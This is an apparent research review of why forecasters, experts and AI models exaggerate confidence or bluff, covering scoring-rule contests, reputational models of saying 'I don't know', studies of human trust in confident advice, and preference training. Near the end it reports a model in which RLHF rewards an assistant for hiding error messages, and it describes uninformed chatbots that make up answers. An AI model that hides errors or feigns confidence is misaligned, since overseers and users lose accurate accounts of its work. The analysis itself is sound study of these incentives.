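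Their solution builds on Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), who in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* proposed paying forecasters their own score minus the average score of the others. Since forecasters can't affect anyone else's score, subtracting it leaves their incentives unchanged. Witkowski and colleagues turn such differences into lottery odds. With two forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, the chance of winning is

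½ + ½ × (own score − rival's score)

In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, the first forecaster now expects to win 50.5% of the time by being honest and 49.9% of the time by reporting 0.91. Honesty gives the better chance, but the outcome is still nearly random. Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no other truthful contest between two forecasters on one event picks the better forecaster more often.

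With many events, the organisers can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the forecasters regard the events as independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches 100% as the number of events grows, though sometimes very slowly. If one forecaster correctly says 0.8 every time and the other always says 0.9, the better one needs about 27,000 events for a 95% chance of winning. Giving the prize to the highest total score would take about 170 events for the same chance if both forecasters stayed honest, so organisers might prefer this ordinary contest and accept some exaggeration.

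Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, show that exaggeration doesn't always disappear from ordinary contests when there are enough events, contrary to what many people assume. They consider one forecaster who knows the true probabilities and rivals who know nothing and can only say 50%. The well-informed forecaster gains by moving halfway toward the rivals, for example by saying 70% when the truth is 90%. In that example, an honest forecaster loses to the rivals if more than 30% of the likely results fail to happen, while one who hedges loses only if more than 40% fail.

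This effect runs opposite to Lichtendahl and Winkler's result. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) describes how contestants accept a worse expected score in return for a more variable one. More variation helps forecasters who are behind, whereas a leader wants less. But the leader's gain from reducing it can be tiny. With 32 events and rivals who stay at 50%, hedging from 90% to 70% removes only about a 0.08% risk of losing.

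But Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will be approximately truthful if each has a real chance of winning and is sufficiently unsure about the other's reports and about the outcomes. The researchers expect these conditions to hold when the number of events is moderate, as in geopolitical tournaments. Over a very long contest, the better forecaster pulls ahead and the conditions no longer hold.

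### Do professional forecasters exaggerate?

Most of the evidence from economic forecasts points to exaggeration, but researchers disagree about why. Some of the best data come from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which about 40 forecasters predict US economic variables every quarter. Marinovic and colleagues found that its forecasts were even more widely scattered than the signed ones in *Business Week*, although the survey is anonymous and forecasters may therefore have less reason to exaggerate. Forecasters often seem to send the survey the same numbers they already prepared for the public.

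Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, used this survey to distinguish the wish to stand out from a general tendency to overreact. A forecaster who wants to stand out should give too much weight to private information and too little to information that everyone has. They used the average forecast from the previous survey as the public information. Forecasters gave that average too little weight and the rest of what they knew too much. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that forecasters' true beliefs differ from each other by 20–80% less than their reported forecasts do.

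They found neither bias in the Greenbook, the forecasts that the Federal Reserve prepares for internal use and releases five years later. This supports the strategic explanation, because the Fed's staff aren't competing for clients. But a large institution produces the Greenbook jointly, and it might weigh evidence better for other reasons. The pattern in the survey would also appear if individual forecasters sincerely overrated their private information.

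Researchers disagree even about the pattern itself. In *Forecaster Misbehavior*, Broer and Kohlhas found that forecasters of US output and inflation in the same survey overreacted to both public and private information. Gemmi and Valchev argue that tests should use only the surprising part of public information, as theirs does, because forecasters have already taken the rest into account.

A different test does not require measuring what forecasters knew. In *Who herds?*, Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) counted how often forecasts above the consensus turned out too high and forecasts below it turned out too low. For honest forecasts, both should happen about half the time. Higher shares suggest exaggeration, and lower shares suggest herding. They found exaggeration among stock analysts.

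Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, applied it to exchange-rate forecasts for nine currencies from 1995 to 2024, with an average of 40 to 50 forecasters per currency. About 77% of forecasters leaned toward exaggeration, compared with around half expected by chance. The 77% figure doesn't measure how much each forecaster exaggerated.

Another test in the same paper provides only weak evidence of herding. Nearly nine in ten forecasters whose earlier forecasts differed from the consensus later revised toward it, but the share fell to less than half when Allayioti and Garratt used an older consensus that forecasters would certainly have seen. Such revisions also have another explanation, because someone who makes an unusually high forecast by mistake will tend to lower it next time, even without looking at other forecasts.

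The strongest evidence against competition making forecasts more extreme comes from stock analysts. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* uses mergers between brokerage firms, which change the number of analysts following a company. In its model, additional forecasters bring forecasts closer together if analysts want to match each other, and spread them out if analysts want to be different. The results strongly favoured matching. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) also found strong herding among analysts who had just changed employers, with no significant effect on their accuracy overall.

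Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that bold earnings forecasts were more accurate than herding ones. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they were experienced, had been accurate before and worked for large brokerages. This fits the idea that cautious analysts hold back useful information, though a bold forecast can also be an honest report of what the analyst believes.

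## Why do experts avoid saying "I don't know"?

The forecasters in these contests could always submit a number, but many experts face questions they can't answer at all, and saying so damages their reputation. Competent people have answers more often than incompetent ones, so "I don't know" counts as evidence of incompetence even when nobody could have known. Backus and Little (2020), in *I Don't Know*, modelled this problem and asked what would make experts admit their ignorance.

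The 2018 working paper version of *I Don't Know* quotes Daryl Morey, a basketball executive who once applied for a job at the consulting firm McKinsey. The interviewers told him to sound more certain. When he replied that he wasn't certain, they answered that clients were paying half a million dollars a year.

### Two reasons for not knowing

In Backus and Little's main example, the head of an environmental agency has to decide how strictly to regulate a chemical, and asks an expert whether it is harmful. The expert is competent with probability p_g. The scientific literature contains an answer with probability p_e. A competent expert finds the answer if there is one, and otherwise learns that there isn't. An incompetent expert learns nothing, not even whether the question is answerable. Experts know whether they are competent, but the agency head doesn't. Suppose first that experts care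 only about how likely the agency head thinks they are to be competent.

Let half of all experts be competent and 60% of questions be answerable, and let the chemical be as likely to be harmful as harmless. Out of 100 experts, 30 are competent and know the answer, 20 are competent but have an unanswerable question, and 50 are incompetent. If everyone were honest, 70 would say "I don't know", and 20 of those would be competent. An expert who admits ignorance would therefore have a reputation of

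p_g(1 − p_e) ÷ [p_g(1 − p_e) + 1 − p_g] = 0.2 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.29

That is well below the 0.5 they started with. An expert who named an answer would have a reputation of 1, because only experts who knew the answer would name one. If nobody ever checks the answers, every uninformed expert would rather guess.

Guessing leads to worse decisions. Suppose the right level of regulation is 1 for a harmful chemical and 0 for a harmless one, and the loss from a mistake is the squared distance from the right level. Without an expert, the agency head chooses 0.5, for a loss of 0.25. Honest advice would lower the average loss to 0.175. If the 70 uninformed experts all guess, only 65% of the answers are right and the agency head can't tell which, so the average loss is 0.228. Guessing removes 70% of the benefit of asking an expert.

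### Why checking the answer doesn't help

An obvious remedy, which Backus and Little call state validation, is to wait until the truth about the chemical comes out and compare it with what the expert said. Suppose the agency head expects honesty, and an uninformed expert guesses anyway. Half the time the guess is right, and the expert's reputation rises to 1.

If the guess is wrong, the agency head can tell that the expert didn't know the answer. But a competent expert with an unanswerable question has exactly the same chance of guessing right as an incompetent one, and so the same temptation to try. A wrong guess reveals nothing beyond what an admission would have revealed, and the expert's reputation is again at least 0.29. The expected reputation from guessing is therefore at least

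p_1 + (1 − p_1) × 0.29 = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.29 ≈ 0.64

where p_1 is the probability of the more likely answer. Admitting ignorance yields 0.29. Even an expert who hates risk would guess, since a wrong guess costs no more than an admission. Test-takers have a similar incentive on benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining.

Guessing is less rewarding once the agency head expects it, but experts still benefit from it. If all 70 uninformed experts guess, 65 of the 100 answers are right, and 40 of those come from competent experts. A right answer is then worth 0.62 and a wrong one still 0.29, so a guess is worth 0.45 on average. Backus and Little also consider a version in which incompetent experts sometimes know the answer, though less often than competent ones, and state validation doesn't produce honesty in that version either.

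The argument depends on a restriction on what the agency head may believe. In an honest equilibrium nobody guesses, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the agency head should conclude from a wrong guess. Backus and Little use Markov sequential equilibrium, which requires experts with identical incentives to behave identically, and requires the agency head to assume this when interpreting even unexpected reports. Without this restriction, the agency head could treat any wrong guess as proof of incompetence. Guessing would then be worth only p_1, and honesty would be possible if admitting ignorance gave the expert a reputation of at least p_1.

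In the example it isn't, because 0.29 is less than 0.5. When half of all experts are competent, even this harsh belief can't make experts honest unless every question is unanswerable. If 90% were competent, an admission would be worth 0.78, and the threat could work. So the restriction matters most when nearly all experts are competent.

Backus and Little don't find the threat credible, because competent experts would be just as tempted to guess. They concede that many more equilibria would be possible if the two kinds of expert had even slightly different incentives. Real evaluators may also be harsher than the theory allows. In Meloso and colleagues' nested-balls experiment, people punished wrong reports more heavily than Bayes' rule justified.

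Dropping the restriction also allows some honesty when nobody checks anything. If the competent experts are honest and 40% of the incompetent ones admit ignorance while the rest guess, every report earns the expert the same reputation, 0.5, so nobody has a reason to change what they say. Backus and Little point out that tiny random penalties for lying would upset this balance.

### Checking whether the question had an answer

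Competent experts are no better than incompetent ones at guessing the answer to an unanswerable question, but they know that it is unanswerable. Under difficulty validation, which uses this difference, the agency head later learns whether the literature contained an answer, but not necessarily what the truth was.

If the agency head expects honesty, a competent expert who says "I don't know" can be confident that the check will bear them out. Their reputation stays at 0.5, whereas a guess would lower it to zero. An incompetent expert is in a harder position. Admitting ignorance exposes them if the question was answerable and leaves them at 0.5 if it wasn't, for an average of 0.2. A guess exposes them if the question was unanswerable and otherwise makes them look competent, for an average of 0.6. All experts are honest only if

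(1 − p_e) × p_g ≥ p_e, or equivalently p_e ≤ p_g ÷ (1 + p_g)

If half of all experts are competent, this means at most a third of questions can be answerable. Even if nearly all were competent, the limit would be just under half.

Difficulty validation alone is also not enough to make experts reveal the answer. If experts care only about reputation and nobody checks the truth, one who knows that the chemical is harmful has the same incentives as one who knows that it is harmless. Under the Markov restriction they have to say the same thing, so the agency head learns at most whether the question is answerable. In the *Supplemental Information for "I Don't Know"* (2020), Backus and Little show that checking the truth as well solves this problem. So does even a slight concern for the quality of the decision, which an expert might have if they could be exposed to the chemical themselves.

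With such a slight concern, their formulas give these results for the example:

| What the agency head later learns | Competent but uninformed experts who admit it | Incompetent experts who admit it | Average cost of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0.228 |
| Whether the claim was true | 0% | 0% | 0.228 |
| Whether the question was answerable | 100% | 20% | 0.218 |
| Both | 100% | 60% | 0.205 |

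Difficulty validation makes every competent expert honest, but most incompetent ones still bluff. As a result, the decision-maker's loss falls only modestly from 0.228, while full honesty would reduce it to 0.175.

Admitting ignorance is safer when a larger share of experts are competent, because an expert who doesn't know the answer is then more likely to be a competent one with a hard question. It is riskier when a larger share of questions are answerable. In the example, if more than two-thirds of questions were answerable, incompetent experts would always guess, and only competent ones would ever say "I don't know".

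Easier questions can lead to worse decisions. With difficulty validation and half of experts competent, raising the share of answerable questions from a third to a half increases the average loss from 0.208 to 0.219. More experts know the answer, but incompetent experts start bluffing, so the agency head can't trust confident reports as much.

Experts who care a lot about the decision will be honest under any of these arrangements. In the example, full honesty requires them to give the decision 2.9 times as much weight as their reputation if nobody checks anything, 1.6 times with difficulty validation and 1.4 times with state validation. So checking the truth does help these experts be honest, slightly more than checking the difficulty does. But if 90% of experts were competent and 75% of questions answerable, difficulty validation would be worse than no checking, raising the required weight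 from 1.2 to 2.1. This is because incompetent experts could no longer pass as competent experts facing a hard question when the question turned out to be answerable.

Backus and Little suggest several ways to check how hard a question is. Peer reviewers can judge whether a study could answer its question without attempting it themselves. An employer can have experts supervise other experts, or ask some experts only whether the evidence is solid. Backus and Little think such checks may explain why academics, who care strongly about their reputations, are often so careful about what they claim. A developer who knew which training questions were answerable could apply the same check to an AI assistant.

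Reputation can also make experts hide what they think they know. In Davies (2022), *Why do experts give simple advice?*, an expert can recommend an action outright or add a condition, such as "only if you have these symptoms". The condition is useful only if the expert is competent, which neither side knows. In one example, the expert starts with a 25% chance of being competent. Giving the condition raises this to 37.5% if the advice turns out right and lowers it to about 6% if it turns out wrong. Simple advice leaves it at 25%, so an expert who fears the loss more than they value the gain may leave the condition out. Simple advice doesn't hurt the expert's reputation in this model because competent and incompetent experts both have a condition to offer, whereas in Backus and Little's model, saying "I don't know" does hurt it.

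### Choosing between an expert and a quack

An honest expert can fare better when the evaluator has to choose between two people. In Hörner and Onuchic (2026), *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, a judge must choose between an expert and a quack without knowing which is which. The truth is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. The expert knows it exactly and the quack knows nothing. Both name a number at the same time, and each wants only to be picked. The judge wants to pick the expert, and has a private signal that is always within a known distance of the truth, say 0.5. The judge can therefore rule out any number more than 0.5 from the signal.

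In the judge's best equilibrium, the expert tells the truth and the quack names a random number from the whole range. The judge can rule out the quack's number 58% of the time, and then knows who the expert is and what the truth is. In the other 42% of cases, the two speakers are equally credible and the judge picks the quack half the time, which is about 21% of all cases.

This equilibrium has to overcome the pull toward the expected answer that Ottaviani and Sørensen found. A quack who says 0 sounds plausible to the judge 50% of the time, compared with only 25% for a quack who says 1. If the judge tossed a coin between plausible reports, the quack would always say 0, and the equilibrium would no longer hold. Instead, the judge tends to favour the more extreme of two plausible reports. When the quack's report is plausible, he is picked 42% of the time if he said 0 and 83% of the time if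 he said 1, so his overall chance is 21% either way.

The quack can't do better by choosing one number over another. The expert can't gain by lying, because the true report is always plausible and a false one might not be.

Hörner and Onuchic attribute the difference from earlier models mainly to the judge's freedom to choose between equally credible speakers. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the expert's payoff is the evaluator's belief, so two equally credible speakers would have to get the same reward, which has the same effect as tossing a coin. But an indifferent judge gains nothing by favouring the extreme report, and one who favoured the more familiar answer instead would bring back the incentive to play safe. Hörner and Onuchic's model also has other equilibria, including one where neither speaker's report carries any information.

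The exact ties disappear if the judge's signal can have errors of any size and large errors are rare. Under some further assumptions, the expert still tells the truth, and the quack still uses the whole range but favours moderate numbers. The expert doesn't have to know the truth exactly, but the proof requires the quack's information to be a noisier version of the expert's, so it fails if the two have independent evidence.

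The quack's strategy also depends on having two speakers. When Hörner and Onuchic replace one of them with a fixed alternative, the quack sometimes favours extreme numbers, because an extreme claim that passes the judge's check is stronger evidence of expertise.

In this model, competition can keep informed experts honest, but nothing makes the quack admit ignorance. In the basic version, the expert always knows the answer, so anyone who said "I don't know" would reveal themselves as the quack. Unlike Backus and Little's model, this one has no competent expert who faces an unanswerable question.

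Hörner and Onuchic apply the model mainly to people comparing two chatbots, only one of which has access to the information needed to answer. In their equilibrium, the informed chatbot answers truthfully and only the other one makes up answers. They also predict that a chatbot with a better reputation will make up safer answers. For example, if the user starts out 60% confident that the first chatbot is the informed one, but it isn't, it uses only the middle two-thirds of the range of answers. If the second chatbot is the uninformed one, it uses the whole range.

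## Do listeners and raters reward confidence?

Listeners usually reward confidence when they can't check what an adviser says, and mostly stop once they see the adviser's errors. In the economic models above, evaluators mostly weigh evidence by Bayes' rule. Real listeners are less predictable, and discussions of them often merge three separate findings: people may believe a confident answer and act on it, they may prefer it to a cautious answer in a side-by-side comparison, and they may still prefer it when they can check the facts. Preference training relies on comparisons, so evidence that users believe confident answers doesn't establish which answers raters will choose.

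### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident, giving more extreme probabilities. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers judged 24 stocks and got the same number right, but two-thirds of the students preferred to hire the overconfident one.

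A proper scoring rule would have given the less confident adviser a better score. Suppose both advisers were right about 16 of the 24 stocks, but one always claimed to be 67% sure and the other 90%. Their Brier scores would be 0.22 and 0.28, and lower is better.

The students seem to have judged accuracy partly by how confident the adviser sounded. They thought the overconfident adviser knew more, and in the third experiment they also credited this adviser with more correct calls. Price and Stone use the term "confidence heuristic" for the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. This assumption is sensible if advisers are honest, because confidence and accuracy often go together, but it fails when advisers can sound more confident without being penalized.

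Advisers who have to sell their advice take advantage of this. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) set up laboratory markets for advice. According to a *New Scientist* article quoted in Neuroscience Marketing's *Convince with Confidence*, volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was but not the adviser's guess. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. Buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but advisers' confidence affected their choices more.

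The escalation disappeared when each buyer could only accept or refuse the advice of a single adviser. Advisers were still overconfident, and overconfidence still helped them sell, so competition made an existing tendency worse. Customers chose the winner here, before they saw the advice, whereas the outcome determined the winner in the forecasting contests described earlier.

### When listeners see the errors

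Other experiments found that confidence can backfire. Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge hypothetical eyewitnesses, and an error damaged a confident witness's credibility far more than a hesitant one's. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that these results differed from Price and Stone's because people could judge the witnesses' accuracy more easily. They tested this with another weight-guessing task.

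In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of ten people from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant had one of four fictional advisers, who had supposedly seen full-body pictures. The confident advisers were 95% sure, on average, that the weight fell within a particular ten-pound range, and the unsure ones were 30% sure. For the first five photographs the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. At the end they rated their adviser's credibility on a five-point scale:

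| | Always right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident adviser | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| Unsure adviser | 3.67 | 2.84 |

Confidence slightly raised the ratings of accurate advisers and lowered those of inaccurate advisers by more. Sah and colleagues take this as evidence that listeners reward calibration, but accuracy affected the ratings much more than confidence did. An adviser who is truly 30% sure will be wrong five times in a row about 17% of the time, so the unsure adviser who kept missing may have been perfectly calibrated. Such an adviser will be right five times in a row only about 0.2% of the time, so the unsure adviser who did this had almost certainly been too modest. Participants still rated the modest adviser much higher. The adviser's accuracy also affected how far participants moved their own guesses toward the advice, while confidence had no significant effect.

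The second study varied how easily people could learn whether the adviser was right. Among 377 new participants, some got this feedback free, some got none, and some could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. Accurate guesses earned up to two tickets each. The table shows how far participants moved from their first guess toward the advice, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way:

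| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The difference in the first row isn't statistically significant, but the other two are. Without feedback, participants followed accurate and inaccurate advisers equally.

The participants who could buy feedback are the most like AI raters, who can often look up an answer but have to spend time on it. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. Confident advisers were also about twice as persuasive as unsure ones among participants who never bought feedback, but confidence made no difference among those who did. This comparison between buyers and non-buyers is weaker evidence, because participants chose whether to buy, and those who did may differ in other ways.

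The credibility ratings didn't always match how much people followed the advice. Participants who got no feedback gave confident advisers an average rating of 3.54, while participants with free feedback gave 4.41 to confident advisers who turned out to be right. But both groups followed these advisers about equally. Preference data record people's judgments of answers, so they may not show how much people would rely on those answers.

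Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, describes how a confident claim persuades more than a hedged one and affects the speaker's reputation more, for better or worse. If errors rarely come to light, the speaker gains that persuasiveness with little risk to their reputation.

Advisers may stay overconfident even when listeners punish them for it. In the experiments reported in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, Van Zant (2021) found that advisers expressed more overconfidence than people who made the same kind of judgment privately, and that the gap persisted after recipients had punished the advisers for it. Advisers exaggerated when others would judge their competence and they had something to gain by looking competent, rather than out of self-deception or a wish to help. Overconfident advice therefore doesn't prove that its audience rewards overconfidence, and advisers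 may have formed the habit in other settings that did reward it.

### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies, with 4,806 participants, comparing advisers who expressed doubt about themselves with advisers who described an event as uncertain. People received advice about an uncertain event, such as a sports result, and then either rated it or chose between two advisers. They thought less of advisers who said things like "I'm not sure, but I think the home team will win", but not of those who gave a range, a numerical probability such as "the home team has a 60% chance of winning", or a statement that one result was more likely than another.

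Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports that when participants had to choose directly between two advisers, most picked the one whose advice included uncertainty. The one exception was that people disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably". This matters for AI assistants because they hedge more often with words like "probably" than with numbers.

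Gaertig and Simmons later measured whether people follow uncertain advice, rather than how highly they rate it. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...* (2023) reports 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who made their own forecasts and then saw one from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points in a football game. Others were also told there was a 75% chance that the total would fall between 30 and 60. In all but one study, people were at least somewhat more likely to choose the advice over their own forecast when the advice included an interval, although not every difference was statistically significant. The pattern held for good and bad advice and for wider and narrower intervals.

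An interval also gives people new information. Someone who has guessed 70 points learns that their forecast is probably far off, which is a good reason to switch. People may therefore switch without liking uncertainty for its own sake, but these studies do show that an adviser can admit uncertainty without losing influence.

Most of these studies used future events, such as sports results, which even a competent adviser can't know for certain. In Backus and Little's terms, admitting uncertainty about these events reveals little about competence, because the listener can see that there is no certain answer yet. But a competent adviser should know the capital of Mauritania, so people may accept a range for a football score and still think less of an assistant that hedges on a question of fact.

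Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found a pattern that fits this explanation. They gave participants a short test of whether people question their first intuition. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the context suggested that the outcome was fairly certain. This reversal appeared both when participants judged one forecaster and when they chose between two.

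Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seem more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next. Advisers could seem more expert even after lowering their average confidence, as long as it varied more. A well-calibrated adviser's confidence will vary between easy and hard questions. But a rater who compares two answers to a single prompt can't reward this variation, because it only shows across several prompts.

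### Acting on an AI's answer

People believe AI answers that sound sure. Zhou and colleagues showed participants only the opening of each reply in the capital cities experiment described earlier. To test what people learn from experience, they then had new participants play 50 rounds with an AI agent called Marvin and told them after each round whether they had decided well. Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking up the answer.

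When Marvin was confident only when right and hedged only when wrong, players made the best choice in 97% of rounds. Another group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and relied on 81% of the confident answers in those rounds, although only 66% were correct. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance, but the problem was Marvin's miscalibration, and the players responded to it reasonably. Relying on a confident answer gained a third of a point on average, so a player who couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones did best by relying on all of them.

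However, the confident errors did lasting harm. In the last 30 rounds, when Marvin was well calibrated again, these players made the right choice only 86% of the time. Players who had instead seen five hedged answers that were right recovered to 98%. With only about 25 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain.

Readers also adjust for how much hedging they expect. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) compared English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They prompted models to express their confidence in words while answering multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used weak expressions such as "I think" in 59% of its Japanese answers and strong ones in 80% of its Mandarin answers. Of its strongly worded answers, 11% were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin.

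Bilingual participants who saw the opening words of replies in both languages were more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than on its English translation, so the extra hedging in Japanese may not protect readers. Hedges are common in Japanese, so readers take each one as less of a warning. Counting an assistant's hedges therefore doesn't show how much readers will doubt its replies.

Hedges help users only if they appear on the right answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with recordings of a puzzle game. A person described a puzzle piece, and an AI model, GPT-4.1, chose one from a set of similar pieces that the person couldn't see. Then 210 new participants read the exchanges and said whether they would accept each move. They were split into five groups, which saw different versions of the model's messages:

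| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges when the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. A plain description of the chosen piece helped considerably, because participants could compare it with what the person had asked for. The description didn't make the model sound any less confident.

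For the group in the third row, the experimenters used the correct answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves. These hedges cut acceptance of those moves from 59% to 34%. A real assistant doesn't have the correct answers to check against, so the next group saw hedges based on the model's own uncertainty. These did not reliably help. Acceptance dropped from 57% to 41% when a wrong move was hedged, which wasn't statistically significant, and from 87% to 49% when a right move was hedged.

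The model's uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors. Of the 42 moves it flagged as uncertain, 29 (69%) were wrong, but so were about 64% of all the moves in the study, so hedging at random would have done almost as well. At that error rate, participants made the right decision on about 67% of moves with the well-placed hedges, 56% with descriptions alone and 54% with the model's own hedges. Participants took both kinds of hedges seriously and had no way to know which were reliable.

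Confidence stated as a number can mislead people in the same way. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked people yes-or-no reasoning questions and how likely they were to be right. Participants were overconfident by about 4 percentage points. Some then saw an AI model's answer, with or without its stated confidence, and could revise their own. Seeing the answer improved accuracy by roughly 6 points but also added 4.2 points to people's overconfidence. Seeing the model's confidence as well added 7.6 points, without a significant further gain in accuracy. The models were badly overconfident, and people didn't discount the models' claims enough.

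Experience can correct some of this. Poelitz and colleagues cite work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated confidence changed what people believed about its answers, but its observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers. Participants in Sah and colleagues' research responded to human advisers in much the same way.

### Choosing between AI answers

The evidence that raters prefer confident AI answers is much weaker than the evidence that users believe them. Zhou and colleagues looked for expressions of doubt and certainty in four public comparison datasets that developers had used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of winning answers and 5.02% of losing ones, so about 47% of the hedged answers had won. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones, a split of 55 to 45 at most. Expressions of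 strong certainty were also slightly more common in losing answers (2.95%) than in winning ones (2.72%).

Optimisation could still amplify this small difference, but the difference doesn't prove that raters are biased against hedging, because hedged answers may be worse. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine models on multiple-choice questions, answers that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time, and answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time. The questions and most of the models were different from those in the datasets, but if the same pattern held there, raters who cared only about correctness would also have rejected hedged answers more often.

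The datasets have other weaknesses as evidence. One of the four is labelled synthetic, so its choices may not come from people. The count also combines different kinds of hedge, although Gaertig and Simmons found that people react differently to "I'm not sure" and to a statement of probability. Finally, the datasets, which Zhou and colleagues examined in 2024, are early ones. They provide little evidence of how raters choose now, when raters may have different instructions and better tools for checking.

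A cleaner test would give raters pairs of answers that make the same claim and differ only in how sure they sound. Only some raters would know whether the claim was true. A preference for the confident version of a true claim would be harmless. If raters preferred the confident version of a false claim only when they couldn't check it, giving them better information would solve the problem. If they preferred it even when they knew the claim was false, developers would have to change what they ask raters to reward.

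Of the experiments described here, Sah and colleagues' come closest to this test, and their results suggest that better information would help. People who learned for free that a confident adviser was wrong gave the lowest ratings. People who had to pay for the same information often didn't buy it, especially when the adviser sounded sure. But each participant judged only one adviser, so the experiments don't show which of two answers they would have picked.

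## Does preference training put an assistant in the expert's position?

Preference training puts an assistant in the expert's position in one respect, because the reward depends on how an answer looks to somebody else. But the evaluator in the reputational models learns the truth afterwards and allows for the way experts shade their reports. A reward model does neither, so it is more like a listener who believes every claim.

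| | Expert in the basic reputational model | Assistant in preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | A client, an employer or the market | Raters, then a reward model trained on their choices |
| What the evaluator sees | One report and, later, the outcome | Two answers to the same prompt |
| Does anyone check the truth? | Always | Only if the rater checks before choosing |
| Does the evaluator allow for exaggeration? | Yes | Raters may, but a fixed reward model doesn't |
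| Does the sender know its own accuracy? | In some versions | Partly, answer by answer |
| What the sender gains | A reputation | A score for that answer |

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models RLHF when raters see only part of what an assistant did. In the model, raters fill the gaps with their own beliefs and tend to choose the option they expect to be better. Even with unlimited comparisons, RLHF then favours the assistant whose behaviour looks best to the raters. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. If raters assume that a clean log means a successful installation, training rewards hiding the errors.

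A confident wrong answer seems to work the same way when the rater can't check the facts, but this is an analogy. Lang and colleagues leave out cases in which the assistant itself tells the raters the outcome.

The timing matters as well. A rater's choice stays in the dataset even if the error comes to light a month later.

The assistant has something like an expert's private knowledge. The token probabilities of the base version of Llama 3.1 70B closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so training could in principle tie an assistant's wording to its chance of being right. This makes the assistant more like experts who know their own ability, and in Ottaviani and Sørensen's Proposition 6 such experts gain by exaggerating. But the evaluator of those experts takes boldness as a sign of ability, whereas a reward model scores confident wording higher if raters chose it more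 often, whatever their reasons.

### An evaluator who doesn't adjust

If every assistant added 0.15 to its stated confidence, a rational reader could subtract it. But a reward model trained before the inflation began would still score the higher numbers as if they weren't inflated.

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, modelled an audience in which some listeners are sophisticated and others believe whatever the sender writes. The sender, such as a stock analyst, wants people to believe something more favourable than the truth. In equilibrium the analyst inflates every claim. Sophisticated listeners still work out the exact truth, but credulous ones end up with false beliefs.

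This analyst has a reason to limit the exaggeration, because credulous listeners might become even more optimistic than the analyst wants. A reward model that favours confidence may keep giving higher scores to more confident answers. The result also requires claims to have no upper limit, but a probability can't exceed 1. With a limit, even sophisticated listeners can infer the truth only up to some threshold, and they lose information above it.

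One advantage of credulity is that senders pass on more precise information when the listener may be naive than when the listener is certain to be strategic. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) found this in *Naive audience and communication bias*, although the resulting decisions are biased.

However, developers can update the reward model with fresh comparisons of the assistant's latest answers, and raters who have noticed that confident answers are often wrong may stop preferring them. Lang and colleagues point out that the gap between looking good and being good would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, but they consider such a rater unrealistic.

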